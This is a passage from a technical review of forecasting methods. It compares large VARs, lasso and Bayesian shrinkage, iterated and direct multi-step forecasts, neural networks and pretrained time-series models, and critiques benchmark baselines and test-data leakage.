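| Least squares, lags chosen by AIC | 5.02 | 7.84 | 1.98 | 2.51 | 1.37 | 1.77 |

The least-squares models with lags chosen by AIC were useless. AIC had worked well for choosing lags in the small VARs of Marcellino and colleagues, but it penalizes coefficients far too lightly when each equation may have more than a hundred of them.

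Nicholson and colleagues concluded that setting coefficients to zero was crucial, because the lasso usually beat the Bayesian VAR. Their figures make this doubtful. In the test with 20 series, the grouped lasso was the most accurate method one quarter ahead, yet it set only 30 per cent of the coefficients to zero. The plain lasso set 91 per cent to zero and did slightly worse. Treating a series' own lags differently from those of other series may have mattered more. The Bayesian VAR they tested had a single setting for the strength of shrinkage, so it could not shrink a series' own lags less than the others.

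The Canadian test also gives some evidence on whether outside series improve a forecast, a question the studies of random pairs left open. With the grouped lasso, adding the American series lowered the MSFE by 1 per cent one quarter ahead and by 5 per cent four quarters ahead. The least-squares model chosen by BIC never used the American series.

### Averaging over random subsets

Random subspace methods also restrain the coefficients, though less obviously. The forecaster picks, say, ten of 100 predictors at random, fits a regression to them and makes a forecast, then repeats this many times and averages the forecasts. A related method regresses the target on random weighted sums of all the predictors.

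Each predictor appears in a tenth of the regressions. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the average forecast therefore gives each one a tenth of its least-squares weight. If they move together, almost any ten of them capture their common movement, so averaging hardly shrinks its effect. The method thus keeps movements that many series share and suppresses those peculiar to one.

Pick and Carpay (2022), in *Multi-step Forecasting with Large Vector Autoregressions*, compared these methods with factor models, the lasso and Bayesian VARs on US data, using both iterated and direct forecasts. The random subspace methods and the lasso gave the most accurate forecasts. This agrees with the lasso's strong results in Nicholson and colleagues' tests, and again suggests that a few factors leave out useful information.

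### Thai inflation

Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri (2025), in *Forecasting in small open emerging economies*, compared iterated and direct methods on Thai inflation, with more than 450 Thai and international indicators. One of their direct equations used a horseshoe prior, which pulls most coefficients almost to zero but leaves a few large ones nearly free. The square roots of the MSFEs were:

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
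|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, two lags, direct | 2.03 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| Factor-augmented VAR, iterated | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.83 | 2.61 |
| Dynamic factor model, iterated | 2.26 | 2.21 | 2.26 | 2.33 |
| Factors, direct | 1.83 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.45 |
| All indicators with horseshoe prior, direct | 1.80 | 2.08 | 2.31 | 2.07 |

At first sight, iterated forecasts are more accurate than direct ones up to six months ahead and less accurate at twelve. For the two factor regressions, the ratio of direct to iterated MSFE falls from 6.6 at one month to 2.2, then 1.4, and finally 0.88 at twelve months.

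The first of these figures is reason for caution, because a direct equation and a VAR with the same factors and lags should give the same forecast one month ahead. Small differences in specification could hardly make one MSFE more than six times the other. The errors of the direct equations also barely change with the horizon, as they would if those equations lacked the latest inflation figures. A difference in the timing of the data would explain both, but the study does not discuss the gap in MSFE. If timing is the cause, the results for short horizons do not show how iteration affects accuracy.

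Timing should matter less at twelve months, but the results at that horizon are mixed. The direct horseshoe equation did best, and the iterated dynamic factor model came second. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri did not iterate a model with a horseshoe prior, so the horseshoe equation's advantage may come from its prior instead of the direct method.

In their twelve-month price forecasts, the direct equation had lost its advantage by 2022–24. The relative MSFE of the two factor regressions was 0.62 before 2019, 0.83 in 2020–21 and 1.05 in 2022–24. That last period contains only three non-overlapping forecasts, and all the figures come from data as they stood in 2025, since earlier versions were not available.

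### Short or long horizons?

Whether restraint helps more at short or at long horizons depends on what the forecaster would otherwise have done. The grouped lasso in Nicholson and colleagues' tests lowered the MSFE by these percentages:

| Test | Compared with the mean, 1 quarter | Compared with the mean, 4 quarters | Compared with least squares and BIC, 1 quarter | Compared with least squares and BIC, 4 quarters |
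|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 American series | 22 | 4 | 18 | 17 |
| 40 American series | 24 | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| Canada | 16 | 9 | 5 | 16 |

The lasso improved on the mean forecast much more at one quarter ahead than at four, because less of the outcome is predictable a year ahead. Its performance relative to least squares showed no clear pattern across horizons. In the 20-series and Canadian tests, least-squares forecasts a year ahead were less accurate than the mean, so much of the benefit of restraining the coefficients came from avoiding that loss. In the 40-series test, forecasts using BIC were almost identical to the mean, so there was no such loss to avoid.

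The right amount of restraint also depends on the horizon. Nicholson and colleagues chose the penalty separately for each horizon. With 20 series, the grouped lasso set 30 per cent of the coefficients to zero at one quarter ahead and 70 per cent at four. An iterated forecast normally uses the same coefficients at every step, so if the penalty shrinks the coefficient on a series' own last value too much, the error compounds, as it does with the downward bias of least squares.

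A large VAR can forecast worse than a simple model even when its coefficients are restrained. For American inflation from 1986 to 2025, Grob and colleagues compared the point forecasts of a Bayesian VAR of about 20 series with those of a one-lag autoregression of the change in inflation. With the Minnesota prior, the VAR's MSFE was 80 per cent higher at one month, 21 per cent at three, 10 per cent at six and 6 per cent at twelve.

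In absolute terms, the VAR's disadvantage in MSFE grew from 0.11 at one month to 0.22 at twelve. But the simple model's own MSFE rose from 0.13 to 3.51, so the VAR's additional error became a much smaller part of the total. The Minnesota prior did little to reduce that additional error. A VAR with a diffuse prior, which barely restrains the coefficients, had an MSFE within 2 per cent of the Minnesota version's at every horizon.

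## Benchmarks of machine-learning forecasters

A neural network is a formula with thousands or millions of coefficients, which a computer gradually adjusts to reduce forecast errors on past data. It can represent curved relationships that a VAR cannot. Someone who replaces a VAR with a network still has to decide how to forecast many steps ahead and whether to model related series together. Machine-learning researchers usually study these choices with benchmarks, in which many models forecast the same public datasets.

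### Reaching distant dates

A forecaster can iterate a one-step network, train a separate network for each horizon, or train a single network that outputs the forecasts for all horizons at once. The last approach dominates research on long horizons, and many machine-learning papers call it "direct" forecasting too. For a linear model fitted by least squares, it gives the same forecasts as a separate regression for each horizon, because each horizon has its own coefficients. In a network, the horizons share intermediate calculations, so training on one horizon affects the forecasts for the others.

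Lim and Zohren (2020), in *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*, warn that small errors at each step of an iterated forecast can accumulate. They add that iteration requires future values of every input, so a network that forecasts only its target has the same difficulty as a single-target equation. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, makes the stronger claim that iterated errors accumulate "geometrically with the horizon length". Errors in a linear model grow this way only if the model is unstable, but such growth is harder to rule out in a nonlinear model.

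### Why a network can drift

A stable linear VAR pulls its forecasts back towards the mean from any starting point, including values far outside the data. Training a network controls its behavior only where there are data. Suppose a fitted model is

y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + 0.05·y(t)³ + 0.4·x(t)

and x halves each period. If y never exceeded 2 in the training data, the cubic term never exceeded 0.4 there. Starting from y = 1.8 and x = 1.5, the iterated forecasts of y with and without the cubic term are:

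| Horizon | With the cubic term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 3.49 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 4.98 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 61.3 | 0.96 |

Both forecasts leave the range of the data in the first period, but only the linear forecast returns to it. In the cubic model, each round multiplies a small error in y by 0.8 + 0.15·y², which is below 1 near the mean and above 1 once y passes about 1.15. This factor is the derivative that Green and colleagues use to measure amplification. A linear model's derivative is the same everywhere, so its eigenvalues determine whether the model is stable.

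Many networks have bounded outputs, so their forecasts cannot explode like this, but they can settle at the wrong level or into a cycle that the real series do not have. The danger is also harder to spot with many series and lags, because each input may be within its usual range even when the combination is absent from the training data.

Iterating point forecasts can also bias a nonlinear model's predictions, even if the model is exactly right, because point forecasts leave out the shocks. This is harmless in a linear model because the shocks average zero. In the cubic model, if next period's y has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, with shocks equally likely in either direction, the average of y³ is 1.75, but the point forecast gives 1³ = 1. Lim and Zohren describe the usual remedy, which is to draw a random value at each step, feed it back, and average over many such paths. This restores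 the shocks but doesn't correct the model's behavior outside the range of its data.

### Iterating in blocks

A network that outputs several steps at once can also iterate, in far fewer rounds than a one-step model. In *To See Far, Look Close*, Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of network to output 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps, then applied each repeatedly until it reached the target horizon. With blocks of 96, a 720-step forecast takes eight rounds. If the network reads the last 720 values, even the eighth round still has 48 real observations among its inputs. This is much milder iteration than that of a one-step model such as a VAR, which would need 720 rounds.

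ETTh1 contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and Weather contains German weather measurements taken every ten minutes. For four of the networks, the MSFEs at a horizon of 720 steps were:

| Network | ETTh1, blocks of 96 | ETTh1, all at once | Weather, blocks of 96 | Weather, blocks of 192 | Weather, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.345 | 0.331 | 0.340 |
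| iTransformer | 0.476 | 0.553 | 0.382 | 0.343 | 0.352 |
| TimeMixer | 0.489 | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.320 | 0.313 |
| TimeEmb | 0.440 | 0.470 | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.317 |

On ETTh1, forecasting in blocks of 96 steps was more accurate than a single 720-step output for all eight networks, by 1 to 14 per cent. On Weather, blocks of 96 were less accurate than the single output for these four networks, and blocks of 192 were more accurate for only two of them.

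Ma and colleagues report that the output length matching the forecast horizon was best in only 23 per cent of cases on ETTh1 and 30 per cent on Weather, and they conclude that this refutes the practice of matching the two. But they compared four output lengths, so the matching one would be best about 25 per cent of the time if length made no difference. They also chose each network's best output length using the evaluation scores, which a forecaster would not have.

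The ETTh1 result is also based on little data. The test period is the last fifth of 17,420 hours, which has room for fewer than five non-overlapping 720-hour forecasts. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues lengthened the horizon until the evaluation data had room for only one forecast, and block-wise iteration again did better on ETTh1.

They attribute this to distant steps dominating the training of a 720-step network. Each horizon pushes the coefficients in some direction, and they found that the directions for near and distant steps were often unrelated and sometimes opposed. The overall direction was closest to that of the most distant segment, partly because that segment covers 384 of the 720 steps and the nearest covers only 96.

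Block-wise iteration performed worse in some cases with short inputs, such as 96 hours of road traffic. Once such a network has forecast one block of 96 hours, its input consists entirely of its own forecasts. Ma and colleagues attribute the worse result to accumulated error.

### The same network with four strategies

Comparisons between published models confuse the strategy with everything else that differs between them. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, kept the part of the network that reads the data fixed and changed only the part that produces the forecasts. Besides iterated, direct and all-at-once forecasts, they tested a method of their own, which treats the forecast as a function of the horizon:

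forecast(h) = θ₁·φ₁(h) + θ₂·φ₂(h) + … + θₖ·φₖ(h)

All series share the φ's, which are curves over the horizon, and the network calculates the weights θ for each series from that series' history. The method can therefore forecast horizons it was not trained on.

They used 16 datasets from past forecasting competitions, with more than 100,000 series, and four types of network. The table shows some results for one type, the LSTM, which reads a series in order and updates a memory as it goes. The last two columns are classical single-series methods. ETS averages past values with declining weights, and ARIMA extends an autoregression with differencing and past shocks. Scores are average root mean squared errors relative to repeating the last value:

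| Dataset | Function of horizon | All at once | Direct | Iterated | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, hourly | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| M3, monthly | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| M4, yearly | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Tourism, monthly | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The new method had a lower error than the iterated network in 58 of the 64 combinations of dataset and network, by 19 per cent on average. It had a lower error than the all-at-once network in 40 of the 64, by 2.6 per cent on average. Iteration was most harmful on the hourly data, where the horizon was 48 steps. It was occasionally the best strategy on yearly data, where the horizon was six steps or fewer.

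This is much stronger evidence against iteration than the tests on economic series, but it concerns iterated networks. ARIMA also feeds its forecasts back as inputs, and its error on the hourly data was less than a third of the iterated LSTM's. Wolff and colleagues also simulated a linear autoregression, and the iterated network had the lowest total error of the four methods at the highest noise level. Their own method was best on two nonlinear processes.

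Their theoretical argument for the new method is less convincing. They prove that it has less estimation noise than direct or all-at-once forecasts, but they assume it has information from every point between the observation dates, which monthly data don't provide. The proof also doesn't cover iterated forecasts.

### Pretrained models and volatility

Until recently, forecasters trained a network on the series they wanted to forecast or on similar ones. A pretrained model, or time-series foundation model, is instead trained on a huge collection of series from many fields, and then forecasts a new series from its history alone, without any fitting. Pretrained models differ in how they forecast many steps ahead. Amazon's Chronos-2 outputs up to 1,024 steps at once, while *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another group's Moirai 2.0 as still iterating at long horizons, with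 several quantiles at each round instead of a single forecast.

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compares nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones. The models forecast daily volatility, calculated from five-minute price changes, for 50 stocks, currencies and futures at horizons of 1, 5 and 22 trading days. The standard econometric model, HAR, regresses volatility on its averages over the last day, week and month, which makes it an autoregression with 22 lags but only three free weights. Log-HAR is the same model applied to the logarithm of volatility.

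Brini iterated HAR and Log-HAR, citing the results of Marcellino and colleagues. Three extended versions add information such as the size of price jumps within the day. Iterating them would require forecasts of the jumps, so Brini fitted these versions directly at each horizon. A VAR of volatility and jumps would have supplied those forecasts, but it was not among the eight models.

The main score, QLIKE, is r − ln(r) − 1, where r is the actual variance divided by the forecast. Forecasting half the actual variance costs 0.31 and forecasting twice as much costs 0.19. Average losses relative to Log-HAR were:

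| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, iterated | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| HAR on variances | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| HAR on variances with jumps, direct | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| TTM, pretrained | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TimesFM 2.5, pretrained | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base), pretrained | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| Lag-Llama, pretrained | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.02 |

The direct model with jumps is much less accurate than the iterated HAR one day ahead but more accurate at 22 days. Compounding errors in the iterated forecasts could explain the reversal, but not the large gap at one day, where iterated and direct forecasts are the same. Brini traced most of that gap to estimating the model on variances instead of volatilities, as the second row shows. The jumps themselves added almost nothing. Log-HAR, which is also iterated, was still the most accurate econometric model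 at 22 days.

TTM, with fewer than a million coefficients, was the smallest pretrained model and the only one to beat Log-HAR on QLIKE at every horizon, though its lead was narrow. All the models forecast too little variance, which QLIKE penalizes heavily. After Brini corrected the average level of each model's forecasts, TTM beat Log-HAR only at the 22-day horizon. By mean squared error, however, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM beat Log-HAR at every horizon.

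### Joint or separate training

A neural network can forecast each series from the histories of all the series, as a VAR does, or only from that series' own past. In *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) compared the two approaches for seven methods on nine datasets. For the second approach, they trained a single model on all the series and applied it to each one separately, so it pooled their data but ignored links between them.

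Their joint linear model regresses each future value on the last 96 values of every series. It is in effect a VAR with 96 lags, fitted directly and without shrinkage, and it is the closest thing to a VAR in these benchmarks. Its MSFEs, and those of the separate linear model, were:

| Dataset | Series | Joint, 48 steps | Separate, 48 steps | Joint, 96 steps | Separate, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
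| Electricity use | 321 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| ETTh1 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| ETTh2, another transformer | 7 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| Exchange rates | 8 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Weather | 21 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Influenza (24 and 36 weeks) | 7 | 2.34 | 2.85 | 2.44 | 2.86 |

Across all seven methods, separate training lowered the MSFE by more than 10 per cent in 95 of 120 cases and raised it by more than 10 per cent in nine. In the transformer and exchange-rate data, the joint linear model fell further behind at the longer horizon. Compounding errors cannot explain this widening gap, because neither linear model used its own forecasts as inputs.

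The number of coefficients is a more likely explanation. For the electricity data, each equation of the joint model has 30,816 coefficients, while the dataset covers only 26,304 hours. The separate model has 96 coefficients per horizon, estimated from the data of all 321 customers. Han and colleagues emphasize change over time instead. They found that the autocorrelations of individual series often differed greatly between the training and test periods, while the average across series was steadier. On ETTh2, the average changed about one-twentieth as much as the most unstable series.

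Both explanations suggest that constraining the joint models should help. When Han and colleagues trained these models to predict residuals and added a penalty on the coefficients, the models beat both original approaches in most cases. The other series did contain useful information, but, as with large VARs, joint estimation without constraints weakened the forecasts.

### What other series add to Chronos-2

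Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating thousands of coefficients on the forecaster's own data. Its 120 million coefficients stay fixed after training. The model uses attention, a calculation that sets how much weight each piece of the input gets. Some layers apply attention across time within one series, and others apply it across the series in a group. Putting each series in its own group turns off attention across series, so the same model can forecast series jointly or separately.

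The researchers trained the model partly on series simulated from VARs. To build the VARs, they drew random networks of which series influence which and gave the links random weights. Using these series and nonlinear examples, the model learned to infer delayed relationships from the history it is given.

On fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, letting Chronos-2 share information across the series in a group raised its average improvement over a seasonal benchmark by 4.1 percentage points. This gain combines the effects of forecasting several series together and of using external factors, whose future values are sometimes known, as with planned promotions. *Chronos-2* (2025), the first report on the model, treats these as distinct tasks.

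Known future values can greatly improve forecasts. Ansari and colleagues forecast river flow in 1,582 German basins and scored the forecasts against always predicting the mean, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chronos-2's median score was 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 with weather data. The forecasts with weather data are conditional, because the task is to reproduce river flow from the rain that actually fell. A specialized group of networks scored 0.90, which Chronos-2 matched only after further training on the river data.

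Two of their tests come closer to what a VAR does because they forecast related series jointly. Joint forecasts of respiratory infections in 31 European countries were more accurate than separate ones at horizons beyond one week. For 110 components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, separate forecasts were about as good as those of ETS and ARIMA, and joint forecasts of related products were significantly better at both three and twelve months.

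The significance test for prices covered thousands of combinations of product and forecast date. Prices of related products rise together and the twelve-month forecasts overlap, so the number of independent results is much smaller. Five years also contain at most five non-overlapping twelve-month periods, and the inflation surge dominates the early ones.

### Baselines, reused data and leakage

Ansari and colleagues name Bayesian VARs among the methods that are hard to beat in economics, but the statistical baselines on fev-bench are all single-series methods. Beating them doesn't show that a network uses links between series better than a VAR would. Mostly the same people built Chronos-2 and fev-bench.

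Some comparisons lack even a naive baseline. Saidd ran 918 experiments with nine networks on hourly prices of currencies, cryptocurrencies and stock indices. ModernTCN had the lowest error in 18 of 24 cases, and 33 of the 36 differences between pairs of networks were statistically significant. But the networks predicted the direction of price changes correctly only 50.08 per cent of the time. The study didn't compare them with a forecast of no change, so the ranking doesn't show whether the best network was useful.

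Researchers also reuse the same data for years. Ma and colleagues' 2026 tests included electricity-transformer, traffic, weather, exchange-rate and influenza data that Han and colleagues had used in 2023. When researchers test hundreds of new designs on a few periods, some will do well by luck, and other researchers copy those.

A pretrained model's training data may also have included the test data. Brini considered this an unlikely explanation for the volatility results, since most pretrained models failed to beat Log-HAR and the one that did had the least capacity to memorize. However, the developers of several models have not fully disclosed their training data.

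A different kind of leakage may explain the largest gain from joint forecasting in these studies. Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*, used Chronos-2 to forecast US government bond yields over the next 21 and 63 trading days. The root mean squared errors, in percentage points, were:

| Maturity | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
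| 3 months | 0.123 | 0.062 |
| 1 year | 0.142 | 0.045 |
| 5 years | 0.223 | 0.036 |
| 10 years | 0.218 | 0.034 |
| 30 years | 0.201 | 0.044 |

The joint errors are implausibly small. If yields roughly follow a random walk, the separate error for the ten-year yield implies a typical change of about 0.05 points in a day, which is more than the joint error over one to three months. The joint errors are also smallest around the ten-year maturity and rise steadily towards the shortest and longest maturities, which have close neighbors on only one side. This pattern would arise if the model were estimating each yield from the others' values on the same future day. The program most likely gave the model the future values of the other yields.

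Das and colleagues argue only against leakage from the training collection. They reason that a model that had memorized the yields would forecast them equally well with or without the other series. Leakage through the inputs would instead produce the gap they found between the two cases.

Testing a pretrained model only on data from after its release rules out memorization, but not leaked inputs. It also requires waiting for new data. For a model released in late 2025, the data available by December 2026 allow only one non-overlapping twelve-month forecast of each series.
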